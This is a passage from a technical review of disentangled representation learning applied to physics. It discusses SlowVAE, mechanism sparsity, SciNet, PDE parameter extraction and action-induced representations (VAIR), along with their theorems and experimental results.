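| KITTI Masks, frames 0.05 s apart | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI Masks, frames 0.15 s apart | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

SlowVAE had no clear advantage on Natural Sprites, even though the changes came from real video. Klindt and colleagues suggest that the score may partly explain this, because it treats shape and rotation as ordered quantities. Replacing the sparse prior on changes with a Gaussian one made the scores much worse, as the theory predicts. Removing the dependence between changes in Natural Sprites did not clearly help, so the false assumption of independence may do little harm there. But Zietlow and colleagues'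 test with faint patterns showed that sparse change can't be the only reason SlowVAE works.

Many physical quantities don't change sparsely. When a pendulum makes small swings of constant width, the change in its angle between frames is proportional to its velocity. The velocity passes through zero quickly, because the acceleration is greatest at that point, so changes near zero are the rarest, whereas SlowVAE's prior assumes they are the most common. A particle's mass and charge, by contrast, normally stay constant throughout a recording, so changes between frames give no information about how to separate them.

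### Few influences between factors

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) allows all the factors to change at every moment but requires each to influence only a few others. Its example is a video of a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot, in which the factors are the objects' horizontal positions. The model receives the images and the commands sent to the robot.

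The positions of the robot, the ball and the tree each depend on their own previous values. The robot's position also depends on the command and on the tree, which it may hit, and the ball's position also depends on the robot and the tree. That makes seven influences. If the latents for the robot and the ball are replaced by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, both new latents depend on the command, the tree and both of their previous values, which brings the total to nine. Lachapelle and colleagues train a VAE to predict the next latents while penalising the number of influences, which favours the separate positions over their sum and difference.

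Their theorem requires the factors to be independent only given their previous values and the actions. The positions of the robot and the ball can therefore be correlated in the data, as they are when the robot pushes the ball. The influences must also vary enough to be distinguishable, and their pattern must identify each factor uniquely. This pattern requirement is met, for example, if every factor influences its own next value and no two factors both influence each other.

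A pendulum doesn't meet the condition on the pattern. Its next angle and next angular velocity both depend on its current angle and angular velocity. The two factors have the same causes and effects, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can separate them. Mutual forces cause a similar problem. If a spring joins two balls, each influences the other, and a model may need an action that pushes only one ball to separate their factors.

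Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten factors, which a random neural network turned into 20 observed numbers. With a suitable penalty, the method recovered the factors clearly better than the baselines, including β-TCVAE, PCL and SlowVAE. Most baselines captured the information about the factors but left them mixed, and the method did no better without the penalty. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to patterns that separate only some of the factors, and predicts which ones will remain mixed.

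### Recovering the constants of a physical system

Sparse influence can also help recover quantities that stay constant during a recording, such as masses and spring constants. In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) consider datasets in which these constants differ between recordings. An encoder turns a whole trajectory into latents, and a decoder uses them with the current state to predict the next one. The two are trained to predict accurately with as few links as possible from the latents to parts of the system.

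Suppose one constant affects only the first part of a system and another affects only the second. If each latent represents one constant, two links between latents and parts are enough. If the latents are instead the sum and difference of the constants, each part depends on both latents, which makes four links.

The theorem guarantees that each latent matches one constant, up to a smooth rescaling, if for every constant i

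∩ₐ Pa(a) = {i}

where a runs over the parts of the system that i affects, and Pa(a) is the set of constants that affect part a. In other words, no other constant may affect everything that i affects. The model must also reproduce the trajectories, and each link must have a distinguishable effect.

Some constants matter only in certain states, such as the masses of two balls when they collide. The condition can then use all of these states together. One of the paper's simulated systems is a particle on a spring that goes slack near the centre, with separate damping for horizontal and vertical motion. If k is the spring constant and cₓ and c_y are the damping constants, the influences are:

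| Part of the system | Spring taut | Spring slack |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal velocity | k, cₓ | cₓ |
| Vertical velocity | k, c_y | c_y |

While the spring is taut, k is the only constant that affects both velocities, so it meets the condition. The damping constants don't, because k affects everything they affect. Once the spring goes slack, each damping constant acts alone, so all three constants can be recovered.

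Baumgartner and colleagues tested four simulated systems, with eight runs of each model. Their decoder, a transformer that can use different links in different states, had scores consistently close to the maximum of 1. A decoder with one fixed set of links did equally well on the two systems where such a set is enough, but failed to separate the masses of five colliding balls. An ordinary neural network predicted the motion about as well, but its scores were lower and more variable on all four systems. The KL term had a weight of only 10⁻⁶, so pressure towards a factorised prior can hardly explain the success.

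These tests were easier than learning from video because the model was given the objects' states instead of pixels, along with the number of constants to find. The researchers also altered one system to meet the condition, by adding a copy of the particle's motion without the spring. In the system of colliding balls, they made each ball's radius proportional to its mass. Otherwise, only the ratios of the masses could be recovered, because doubling every mass doesn't change the motion in elastic collisions. Similarly, if two springs always pull in the same way, only their combined strength can be recovered.

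A particle's mass and charge fail the condition if the only evidence is its acceleration in an electric field, which depends on both. Other recordings could separate them. When a spring of known stiffness pulls the particle where there is no field, the particle's acceleration depends on its mass but not its charge. When the particle repels a second particle whose mass and charge never vary, the second particle's acceleration depends on the first one's charge but not its mass. With both kinds of evidence, mass and charge each meet the condition, even if they are correlated across the dataset.

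## What these models recover from simulated physics experiments

A model trained on a physics experiment can succeed in three separate ways: predicting well, using the right number of variables, and finding the right variables. A model of a pendulum does all three if its latents encode the angle and angular velocity, but only the first two if they encode the sum and difference of those quantities. The models in the studies below commonly predict well and often use the right number of variables. Those that also find the right variables usually have help from how the researchers generated the data or from an assumption about how the variables change.

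### How SciNet answers questions

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020; first released as a preprint in 2018) describes SciNet, a neural network that imitates a physicist who summarises observations in a few parameters. Its encoder receives an observation, such as the first few seconds of a particle's path, and outputs latents. Its decoder receives the latents and a question, such as where the particle will be at a later time. The decoder never receives the observation itself, so the latents must contain all the information from it that the answer requires.

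An autoencoder has to store whatever it needs to reproduce its input, but SciNet can leave out anything that no question depends on. For a particle moving at constant speed, answering questions about its later position requires its starting position and its speed. If every question were about how far it travels in a given time, speed alone would be enough.

Training minimises the squared error of the answers plus β-VAE's KL term, with β between 0 and 0.1 depending on the experiment. Iten and colleagues also prove that if the answers depend on n separate quantities, a smooth decoder needs at least n latents. A smooth function of fewer variables cannot produce all the answers, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. Without the smoothness condition, one latent would be enough, because a single real number has infinitely many digits and could store several others. The proof does not determine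 which n quantities the latents should represent.

They tested SciNet on four kinds of simulated experiment:

| Experiment | Latents available | Prediction error | What the latents stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 3 | Under 2% of the amplitude | Damping and spring constant, separately |
| Collision | 1 | Under 4% of the rod's length | Total angular momentum |
| One or two qubits | Up to 5 or 9 | Falls until there are 2 or 6 latents | Not identified |
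| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | 2 | Under 0.4% of a full circle | Mixtures of the planets' angles seen from the Sun |

### Three successes for the pendulum

For the pendulum, SciNet received 50 positions recorded over five seconds and had to predict the position at any time up to ten seconds. The spring constant and the damping differed between recordings, while the mass and the starting position stayed the same. SciNet predicted the position well and used a separate latent for each of the two quantities that varied. One latent followed the damping almost linearly, another followed the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant.

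Independence can't fully explain the separation, since any two independent factors can be mixed into new variables that are also independent. Rolínek and colleagues' argument about encoder noise may explain the rest. Independent noise favours separate latents when the factors' effects on the data are perpendicular and unequal. More damping makes the pendulum's swings smaller, which matters most at the turning points, while a stiffer spring changes their timing, which matters most as the pendulum passes the middle. Each effect is large where the other is small, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Over the ranges in this experiment, the spring constant also changes the positions almost four times as much as the damping does. Another pair of constants might not meet these conditions.

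Iten and colleagues describe the second latent both as the spring constant and as the frequency. These are not quite the same, because the frequency also depends on damping. In this experiment, damping lowers the frequency by at most 2%, while the spring constant changes it by about 40%, so it is hard to tell which of the two the latent represents.

### A conserved quantity that mixes two factors

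In the collision, a free particle hits another particle that is rotating on the end of a rod. SciNet received five noisy positions of each particle from before the collision. The question gave the free particle's path afterwards, and SciNet had to predict where the rotating particle would be at a given time. The total angular momentum J is enough for this, because the collision doesn't change it. With both masses and the rod's length equal to 1,

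J = ω − v

where ω is the rotating particle's angular velocity before the collision and v is one component of the free particle's velocity.

The simulation varied ω and v separately, so J is a mixture of two factors of variation. A standard disentanglement score would be higher for a model with one latent for ω and another for v, but J is the right variable for the question here.

This case is not evidence for the independence assumption, because a single latent leaves nothing to disentangle and β was zero. Iten and colleagues also chose the number of latents themselves rather than having SciNet determine how many were enough.

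### The right number without the right variables

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Describing a pure state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, or 2 × 2ⁿ real ones. The overall size and phase have no physical effect, which removes two real parameters, so one qubit needs two and two qubits need six.

SciNet received the outcome probabilities of 10 measurements on one qubit, or 30 on two, and had to predict the probability for a further measurement. Iten and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of latents, keeping the best of three runs for each. The error stopped falling at two latents for one qubit and six for two qubits. When the measurements did not fully determine the state, the error stayed high even with more latents, so the method can also reveal incomplete data.

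They did not work out what the latents meant. One difficulty is that a qubit's states form a sphere. Longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0 between neighbouring points, and a continuous encoder can't reproduce that jump, which is why a third latent slightly improved the predictions for one qubit. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics* (2021) avoids the problem by covering the set of states with patches, each with its own coordinates, like the maps in an atlas.

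### The planets and the constant step

In the astronomical example, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for up to 50 weeks. The data were weekly observations covering Copernicus's lifetime, simulated with circular orbits. After encoding the first observation, the network could only add a fixed, learned amount to each latent every week.

This rules out using the observed angles as latents, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards in the sky. Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7, so these angles fit the rule. Their sum advances by 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by 3.2, so linear combinations of the angles can fit it too. The paper's plots show that SciNet stored such combinations, although the paper's summary of this example describes the latents as the angles themselves.

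SciNet's switch to a Sun-centred description is still impressive, since the data contained only angles seen from Earth. The switch depended on constraining how the latents change over time, and requiring them to be independent would not have been enough to produce it.

### Does separate variation imply independence?

Iten and colleagues justify the independence assumption by arguing that physically relevant parameters "can be varied independently and are therefore uncorrelated in the experimental data". But parameters that can vary independently may still be correlated in the data, as height and foot length are. The damping and stiffness of an oil-damped spring can also be correlated if nobody controls the temperature, because warmth reduces both.

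The paper's conclusion is more careful. It limits the result to "uncorrelated sampling" and leaves correlated parameters to future work, which it expects to need further criteria based on what one can do with a system. (With correlated factors, Träuble and colleagues' proposition implies that a factorised prior fits best when the latents are entangled.)

In a simulation, uncorrelated sampling is easy because the program draws each parameter separately. To do the same in a laboratory, an experimenter has to know which quantities to vary and be able to set each one without changing the others. That is possible for a spring constant, but an experimenter looking for an unknown quantity can't make sure that it is uncorrelated with the known ones.

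### Constants in partial differential equations

*Extracting Interpretable Physical Parameters from Spatiotemporal Systems using Unsupervised Learning* (Lu, Kim and Soljačić, 2020) applied a VAE to waves and fluids. Partial differential equations, whose constants differed between recordings, describe how such systems change over space and time.

The encoder takes one part of a recording and outputs five latents. The decoder uses these latents and the first frame of another part of the same recording to simulate what happens next. Since the decoder has the starting state, the latents only need to describe the law of motion. The decoder applies the same local rule everywhere, and the latents set the numbers in that rule.

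| Equation | Constants that varied | Latents used | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | Damping | 1 | 99.3% |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger (light pulses) | Strength of the nonlinearity | 1 | 99.7% |
| Convection–diffusion (dye in a moving fluid) | Diffusion rate and two components of the drift velocity | 3 | 96.3% for diffusion, 99.7% and 99.8% for drift |

The model found the right number of constants in every case, and adding about 10% noise to the data hardly changed the results. However, the number it finds depends on β, and Lu and colleagues chose the value that kept the most latents in use while they remained independent and clearly distinct from the unused ones.

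A model can find the right variable without making accurate long-term predictions. Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system such as these waves, yet the latent matched the damping almost perfectly. When trained on only ten recordings, the model still identified the damping, though less precisely.

The figures for drift come from fitting each velocity component to two latents together. One of these latents alone explained 20% of the variance in the horizontal component and 82% in the vertical one. The simulation drew both components from the same Gaussian distribution, and the equation has no preferred direction, so nothing distinguished these axes from rotated ones. Mixing the components is harmless for a velocity, because the choice of axes is arbitrary, but mixing mass and charge would not be.

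Lu and colleagues also simulated light pulses in 200 optical fibres. They separately varied two radii and two permittivities of the fibre's core. Permittivity measures how a material responds to an electric field. The model used three latents. Two directions in latent space corresponded to the pulse's group velocity and to its second-order dispersion, which describes how the pulse spreads out. Linear fits explained 96.6% and 86.3% of the variance in the corresponding coefficients. The model had found quantities that govern the pulse's motion instead of the four properties they had varied.

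They could not interpret the remaining direction until they changed it while holding the others fixed and watched the predicted pulse. It represented a phase velocity that imperfect preprocessing had left in the data. Higher-order dispersion also affected the pulses, but it had no latents of its own because it was correlated with the group velocity and second-order dispersion. The number of latents in use therefore reflects how many quantities vary independently in the data, including artefacts, and can be smaller than the number of terms in the equation.

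### Changing the prior for flow through porous ground

Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021) had less consistent success in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*. They simulated fluid flowing through porous ground from one well to another. Two factors determined the ground's permeability at each point, and the VAE took maps of the resulting pressure and velocity as input. It had two latents and the ordinary VAE objective (β = 1).

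Two identical networks that started from different random weights reached almost the same loss, −9.50 and −9.42, but only the first was almost perfectly disentangled. Without the true factors, researchers could not have told from the loss that the second was less disentangled.

They then replaced the standard Gaussian prior with a hierarchical one. A second, smaller VAE learns this prior during training and adds less than 0.05% to the number of trainable parameters. The learned prior can, for example, have a different width in each direction, so rotating the latents changes the KL term.

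| True factors | Standard Gaussian prior | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Two, standard Gaussian | Disentangled in some runs | – |
| Two, Gaussian with a different mean and width | Never disentangled | Disentangled |
| Two, in four clusters at the corners of a square | Never in 50 runs | About half of 50 runs |
| Three, in clusters | – | Never fully in 20 runs |

With four clusters, the latents in the failed runs with the hierarchical prior were usually rotated by about 45 degrees. Jacobsen and Duraisamy suspect that training got stuck in a local minimum, where any small rotation increases the loss but a large one would reduce it. They expect the problem to grow with more factors, because there are more ways to rotate the latents.

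They blame the standard prior because rotating the latents does not change the KL term. But their calculation, like Mathieu and colleagues' proof, allows noise that is correlated across latents, which their encoder can't produce. Their objective can therefore favour some rotations over others, though evidently not strongly enough here.

In the second row of the table, the hierarchical prior can't have learned the axes from the factors' distribution either, because that distribution is equally wide in every direction. The factors' unequal effects on the ground's permeability probably helped it find them.

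A few labels worked better than changing the prior. Disentanglement became consistently good once about 1% of the samples had labels, or about five in a training set of 512. With 3% to 8% labeled, different runs learned almost identical latents. The training loss hardly changed, so the labels were selecting among representations that fit the data about equally well. When the factors were correlated, Jacobsen and Duraisamy never saw complete disentanglement without labels.

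### Counting state variables in video

All these experiments were simulated, and most used measurements that a physicist had already chosen. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from video instead in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, the published version of the work that produced the pendulum recordings.

Kramer describes the method in *Learning state variables for physical systems*. First, an encoder and a decoder learn to predict the next frames through a layer with many more latents than necessary. An algorithm then uses the distances between neighbouring points to estimate how many dimensions the latents occupy. Doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie on a curve, and roughly quadruples it if they lie on a surface. Finally, a second autoencoder compresses the latents to the estimated number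 of variables.

Columbia Engineering (2022), the school where the researchers worked, reports that the method estimated 2.05 variables for a single pendulum and 4.7 for a double pendulum. A double pendulum actually has four, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The researchers considered 4.7 close enough and used four variables, but someone who did not know the answer would probably have rounded it to five. The method gave 8 variables for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable "air dancer" and 24 for a fire, where there is no known answer to compare with.

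The four variables for the double pendulum predicted its motion well, but they did not clearly match the textbook ones. Two corresponded loosely to the arms' angles. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, and found no good match. When they restarted the program, the number of variables stayed the same but the variables themselves changed.

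Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, suggested that some phenomena may look complex because we describe them with the wrong variables. That may be true, but getting different variables after each restart is weak evidence for it. The method rewards accurate prediction with few variables, and any smooth, reversible remixing of angles and velocities can meet both requirements. We would therefore expect the variables to change even if the textbook ones were the simplest possible. Kramer adds that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to work out what they mean.

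Later work has tried to make such variables more usable. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) presents a method that requires them to change smoothly over time and learns how fast they change in each state. This makes their motion easier to analyse, but many mixtures of the physical variables also change smoothly. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) still describes finding state variables as a challenge.

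### Learning the law of motion as well

*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) extended SciNet so that its latents no longer need to advance in constant steps. An extra network outputs the rate at which each latent changes, and a numerical solver adds up these changes, so the model learns its variables and their equation of motion together. Li and colleagues trained models with different numbers of latents and chose the one with the fewest whose loss was not much higher than that of larger models.

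On simulated data, this method gave the expected number of latents: two for the planets, two for an object moving under gravity, two for a quantum particle and four for a particle with spin. The predictions were accurate, and the learned rates of change agreed with the known equations. But the latents always mixed physical quantities, such as an object's distance r and its velocity dr/dt.

Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues removed the random noise from the latents because the noise made training unstable. That noise normally helps a VAE choose its axes. The independence assumption could not have separated distance from velocity either, because only the starting distance varied between simulations, and at any given moment it determined both.

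They then assumed that the equation of motion is second-order, as Newton's is, with the second latent equal to the first one's rate of change:

dh₁/dt = h₂
dh₂/dt = f(h₁, h₂, r₀)

where r₀ is the starting distance. With this constraint, h₁ matched the distance and h₂ the velocity, apart from scale and a constant shift. If h₁ were the sum of distance and velocity, h₂ would have to be the sum of velocity and acceleration. Gravity is not proportional to distance, so that is not a linear combination of distance and velocity. The constraint therefore excludes the mixtures found earlier, though some nonlinear ones remain possible. For the quantum particle, the same assumption separated the wave function from its slope.

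It failed for the particle with spin, which has two wave functions, ψ₁ and ψ₂. In a magnetic field of strength B and a potential V, they obey

ψ₁″ = (V + B)ψ₁
ψ₂″ = (V − B)ψ₂

where each pair of dashes means differentiating twice with respect to position. A little algebra shows why the assumption does not help. The sum s = ψ₁ + ψ₂ and the difference d = ψ₁ − ψ₂ obey

s″ = Vs + Bd
d″ = Vd + Bs

which are also second-order equations. The model observed only the total density, ψ₁² + ψ₂², and this equals (s² + d²)/2. The mixed variables therefore satisfy the constraint and predict the data exactly as well as the original ones. An experiment that measured ψ₁² alone would treat the two descriptions differently, because its result depends on only one of the original wave functions but on both s and d.

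## Defining physical quantities by the experiments that need them

For the particle with spin, measuring one wave function alone would have separated the two. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (Nautrup, Metger and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) turns this idea into a method that gives a quantity its own latent if some experiments need that quantity but not the others.

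### Mass, charge and their sum

Physicists describe a particle by its mass m and charge q rather than by m + q and m − q. Independence can't explain this choice, because both pairs carry the same information and the quantities in either pair can be independent. Nautrup and colleagues explain it by noting that some questions about a particle involve only its mass, some only its charge, and some both, while few if any involve only m + q.

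One can turn this into a count of how many latents each question needs:

| Question depends on | Latents m and q | Latents m + q and m − q |
|---|---|---|
| Mass only | 1 | 2 |
| Charge only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The count does not depend on how often each combination of mass and charge occurs, so it favours mass and charge even if they are correlated. Very strong correlation could still cause problems in practice, since m + q alone would then give a fairly accurate estimate of either quantity. The questions also have to differ, because if every question involved both mass and charge, each would need two latents under either description and the counts would be equal.

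### One encoder and several decoders

The network extends SciNet, which relied on independence to separate its latents. A single encoder turns an observation into latents, and several decoders each answer their own kind of question. Between the encoder and each decoder is a filter that lets only some latents through. Nautrup and colleagues think of the encoder and decoders as agents that have to communicate efficiently, so the training loss has two parts:

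loss = squared errors of the answers + weight × total number of latents passed to the decoders

A latent that goes to two decoders counts twice. Each filter stays the same for every observation and question, because whether an experiment involves charge should not depend on the individual particle.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, so the network can't directly learn a filter that is either open or closed. Nautrup and colleagues use noise instead. The network learns a noise level σ for each decoder and latent, measured relative to how much the latent varies across the data. A small σ lets the latent's value through to the decoder, and a large one hides it. In the loss, the number of latents is replaced by the sum of −ln σ over all decoders and latents, which falls as the noise increases.

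Suppose the mass m and charge q are standardised and uncorrelated, and every answer requires a noise level of 0.1 in the quantities it depends on. If the latents are m and q, a decoder that needs only the mass incurs a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If the latents are (m + q)/√2 and (m − q)/√2, the decoder needs both at the same noise level, and the penalty is 4.6. The total penalty for the three kinds of question in the table is 9.2 with mass and charge, and 13.8 with the sum and difference. For a Gaussian latent, the decoder also receives almost exactly 2.3 nats, so the penalty roughly measures information.

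The loss contains no factorised prior or other term that favours independent latents. It does include a weight, and the noise acts like a set of open and closed filters only if this weight is chosen to suit the problem.

### Two charged particles

The main physics test simulates two particles whose masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂ vary between examples. The encoder receives each particle's positions after a collision with a known mass, and its positions as it moves near a known charge. Four decoders then use the encoder's output to aim shots.

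Two of the decoders each choose the angle at which a projectile should hit one particle so that the particle flies under gravity into a hole. Each needs only the mass of its particle. The other two decoders must make a particle roll into a hole while the other particle, fixed in place, attracts or repels it. In every case, the question gives the projectile's speed.

After training, one latent followed m₁ and another followed m₂, and neither depended on the charges. The third roughly followed the product q₁q₂, which sets the strength of the electric force between the particles. Each gravity decoder received the mass of its own particle, and each electric decoder received its particle's mass and q₁q₂. No question required either charge alone, so the network did not store the charges separately.

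It could not have stored all four quantities anyway, because it had only three latents. This limit may also help to explain why the product appeared. The right angle for an electric shot depends on how strong the electric force is compared with the particle's kinetic energy. For a given projectile speed, this comes down to one number per particle. For particle 1 it is

s₁ = q₁q₂(m₀ + m₁)² / m₁

where m₀ is the projectile's mass. With four latents, a network could store m₁, m₂, s₁ and the corresponding s₂, and pass just one latent to each decoder. That makes four transmissions instead of six, so the cost would favour s₁ and s₂ over the more familiar product of charges.

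In a variant with four latents, Nautrup and colleagues used two encoders, each of which received the recordings of only one particle. Neither encoder could calculate q₁q₂, and the latents followed q₁ and q₂ separately. The decoders' questions were the same as before, so the extra separation came from restricting what each encoder could observe. Whoever sets up this restriction has to know which measurements concern which particle.

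### Qubits and a grid

The quantum test used two qubits, and the encoder received the outcome probabilities of 75 fixed measurements. Iten and colleagues had considered pure states, which take six numbers to describe. Here the states could also be mixed, meaning there is ordinary uncertainty about which quantum state the qubits are in. Mixed states take 15 numbers to describe. One decoder had to predict measurements on the first qubit, another on the second, and a third had to predict joint measurements on both.

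The network had 20 latents and used 15. The two single-qubit decoders each received three latents, with no overlap, and the joint decoder received all 15. The remaining nine therefore describe how the qubits are correlated. This is better evidence than the charged-particle example because the network left five available latents unused.

However, the latents within each group of three stored combinations of the qubit's three standard coordinates instead of one coordinate each. Any decoder that needed one of these coordinates needed all three, so separating them would not have reduced the loss.

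The last test used a 12 × 12 × 12 grid of positions. Nautrup and colleagues first used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train three programs to reach a target by the shortest path. The first program's target always lay in the same x–y plane as its starting position, the second's in the same y–z plane, and the third's in the same x–z plane. The decoders then had to predict the trained programs' moves. Each coordinate mattered to two of the three programs and got its own latent.

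### Action-induced representations

These tests do not show when the method is guaranteed to succeed. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, by Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, defines the problem precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. In the paper, an action is an experiment that leaves the system's factors unchanged, such as weighing a particle to find its mass, whereas an intervention deliberately changes a factor.

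Let x be an observation of the system, A an action or a permitted combination of actions, and y_A(x) the outcome. An action-induced representation consists of an encoder that turns x into latents z, a list for each A of the latents it uses, and a decoder φ_A for each A such that

φ_A(z_A) = y_A(x)

where z_A contains only the latents on A's list. This definition allows waste, because every list could contain every latent. A minimal representation has to meet further conditions:

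- Every latent is on the list of at least one action.
- Each possible outcome of an action corresponds to exactly one setting of the latents on its list, and these latents change continuously with the outcome.
- From any possible setting, each latent can change slightly while the others stay fixed.

Suppose one action measures a particle's weight, mg, and another measures the force qE on it in a known electric field. The latents m and q form a minimal representation. So do m² and 2q, since the definition does not fix a latent's scale. The latents m and m + q do not, because the decoder would need both to calculate the electric force, and many pairs of values give the same force.

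The result changes if the experimenter can measure the weight alone, or the weight and then the electric force, but never the electric force alone. The combined measurement gives a pair of numbers, so its outcome can correspond exactly to a setting of two latents. The pair m and m + q is then minimal, and so is the pair m and q.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 applies to any two minimal representations of the same experiments. For any group of actions, the latents that all the actions use in one representation determine the latents that they all use in the other, and vice versa, whatever the values of the remaining latents. The theorem assumes that the possible settings form a convex set, which means that the line segment between any two possible settings contains only possible settings.

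If the actions in a group share exactly one latent, every minimal representation contains that latent up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling. If they share several, a minimal representation can mix those latents with each other but not with the rest. A group can consist of a single action, so an experiment that needs only one latent is enough to determine that latent up to such a rescaling.

The proof starts from an unshared latent in one representation, meaning one that at least one action in the group doesn't use. Changing this latent leaves that action's outcome the same. In the other representation, the same outcome means the same values for all the latents on that action's list, including the shared ones. Changing an unshared latent in one representation therefore can't change the shared latents in the other. Because of convexity, larger changes can be covered in small steps along a straight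 line.

This argument does not use probability. The values of mass and charge could fill a narrow, slanted band, which violates both independence and factorised support, as long as the band is convex and has some width. However, the theorem requires noise-free outcomes and observations that reveal all the factors.

The theorem does not guarantee that a latent outside every overlap will be separated from the others. Suppose the experimenter can either measure the weight alone or measure the weight and then the electric force. Both options need the mass, so the mass is fixed. Only the second needs the charge, so the latent that encodes the charge can also include the mass, as in m + q.

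Some sets of experiments have no minimal representation. Suppose three experiments measure mg, qE/m and q, with g and E held constant. Each outcome is a single number, so each needs its own latent, but the product of the first two quantities determines the charge, which therefore can't vary while they stay fixed. Adding the experiment that isolates the charge removes the guarantee that a minimal representation exists.

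Replacing the conditions with a simple count of latents does not solve this problem. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues consider four experiments whose outcomes are q, m, qm and q/m:

| Experiment measures | Latents q and m | Latents qm and m |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1 | 2 |
| m | 1 | 1 |
| qm | 2 | 1 |
| q/m | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The two descriptions tie, so the count alone can't identify charge as the better latent.

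### VAIR and its two encoders

To find minimal representations, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues built a VAE called VAIR with two encoders. One encoder receives the observation and outputs the mean of each latent. The other receives only the action and outputs the amount of noise in each latent. The decoder predicts the outcome from the noisy latents and the action.

Training uses the β-VAE objective, with β set to 0.01 or 0.001. The KL term increases the noise in latents that an action doesn't need. The noise levels therefore serve the same purpose as Nautrup and colleagues' filters, and a researcher can use them to tell which experiments use which latents.

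Theorem 1 is about minimal representations, not about the training of VAIR. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues give a plausible argument that the pressure to add noise leads towards a minimal representation, but they don't prove it, so evidence that it does has to come from tests.

### A test with four factors

The first test has four abstract factors, c₁ to c₄. An observation consists of ten numbers, each the sine of a random weighted sum of the factors. One action's outcome depends on c₁ and c₂, and the other's depends on c₂, c₃ and c₄. Since only c₂ affects both outcomes, it is the factor that the theorem's guarantee covers.

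They compared VAIR with four other VAEs of about the same size:

- a β-TCVAE that reconstructs the observation and never receives the action
- a β-VAE whose encoder receives the observation and the action, and whose decoder predicts the outcome
- the same β-VAE with the action also given to the decoder
- the previous model with β-TCVAE's penalty on total correlation

Every model had six latents, and they trained each one 20 times, with new random data and starting weights each time.

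VAIR separated c₂ almost completely, as measured by the mutual information gap. The two models whose decoders received the action separated c₂ better than the β-TCVAE did, but clearly worse than VAIR. Their encoders also receive the action and stop recording factors that the current action doesn't need, so the same system can have different latents depending on the experiment.

VAIR's scores for the other three factors, c₁, c₃ and c₄, were much lower. In one trained model, one latent encoded only c₂, another encoded mostly c₁ with a little c₂, two encoded mixtures of the factors needed for the second action, and the remaining two were unused. The model with the action in its decoder and a penalty on total correlation had a higher average score than VAIR on c₁, c₃ and c₄. The penalty was therefore still useful for factors that the theorem doesn't cover, in data that suited it. Muñoz-Gil and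 colleagues suggest adding it to VAIR.

### When the experiments need q/m

That combination would have worked against VAIR in their next test, which used particles with different masses and charges. The mass action hits the particle with a heavier, uncharged test mass M that moves at speed v. The particle then moves at a constant speed of

2Mv / (M + m)

which depends on its mass but not its charge. The electric action switches on a uniform electric field, which gives the particle an acceleration of qE/m. The encoder receives the paths that result from both actions, with 200 time steps each, and the decoder has to predict the path for whichever action it is given. VAIR had two latents.

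Muñoz-Gil and colleagues found that one latent encoded m and was active only for the mass action, while the other encoded q/m and was active only for the electric action. They had expected one latent for mass and another for charge, with the electric action using both.

This follows from the definition of minimality. The path in the electric field depends only on the ratio q/m. With the latents m and q/m, each action uses one latent. With m and q, the electric action would need both, and many pairs of values would predict the same path. Neither action depends on charge alone, so charge has no latent of its own in a minimal representation.

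The latents m and q/m are also statistically dependent if mass and charge are independent. For example, if the logarithms of mass and charge are independent and have equal variance, the logarithms of m and q/m have a correlation of −0.71. A penalty on total correlation would push the model away from these latents, even though they are the simplest for predicting the experiments.

### An uncontrolled magnetic field

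Muñoz-Gil and colleagues then added a magnetic field that the experimenter can't switch off, which adds a circular motion to the particle's path in both experiments. When the field was weak, ignoring it reduced accuracy only slightly, and the latents hardly changed. As the field became stronger, both latents gradually became active for both actions, and each eventually encoded a mixture of mass and charge.

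They explain that each action now requires both factors, so any reversible mixture of the factors is also minimal. If all the experiments involve the same quantities, comparing the experiments gives no reason to separate those quantities.

But the paper's formulas imply that one latent should have stayed separate. The circle's radius is mv₀/(qB), where v₀ is the particle's initial speed and B is the strength of the magnetic field. The particle's rate of turning is qB/m. Both depend on mass and charge only through q/m, and so does the acceleration in the electric field. The electric action should therefore still need only q/m, while the mass action needs two latents. By Theorem 1, q/m would then stay in its own latent, and only the other latent could be a mixture. Both latents were mixed, which suggests that VAIR did not find a minimal representation here.

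### How the choice of experiments decides the concepts

The minimal representation can change completely with the experiments, even for the same particles:

| Available experiments | Minimal latents, up to rescaling |
|---|---|
| Weight; electric force | m and q |
| Weight; weight and then electric force | m and any suitable second quantity, such as q or m + q |
| Collision; path in an electric field | m and q/m |
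| Weight; path in an electric field; charge | None |
| Weight with the electric field pointing down; weight with it pointing up | mg + qE and mg − qE |

The last row is an exception to the claim that hardly any experiment needs only m + q. A scale in a vertical electric field measures gravity and the electric force together, so its reading depends only on a weighted sum of mass and charge. If the experimenter could reverse the field but not switch it off, the minimal latents would be the weighted sum and difference, so the method can favour the kind of mixture it was meant to exclude.

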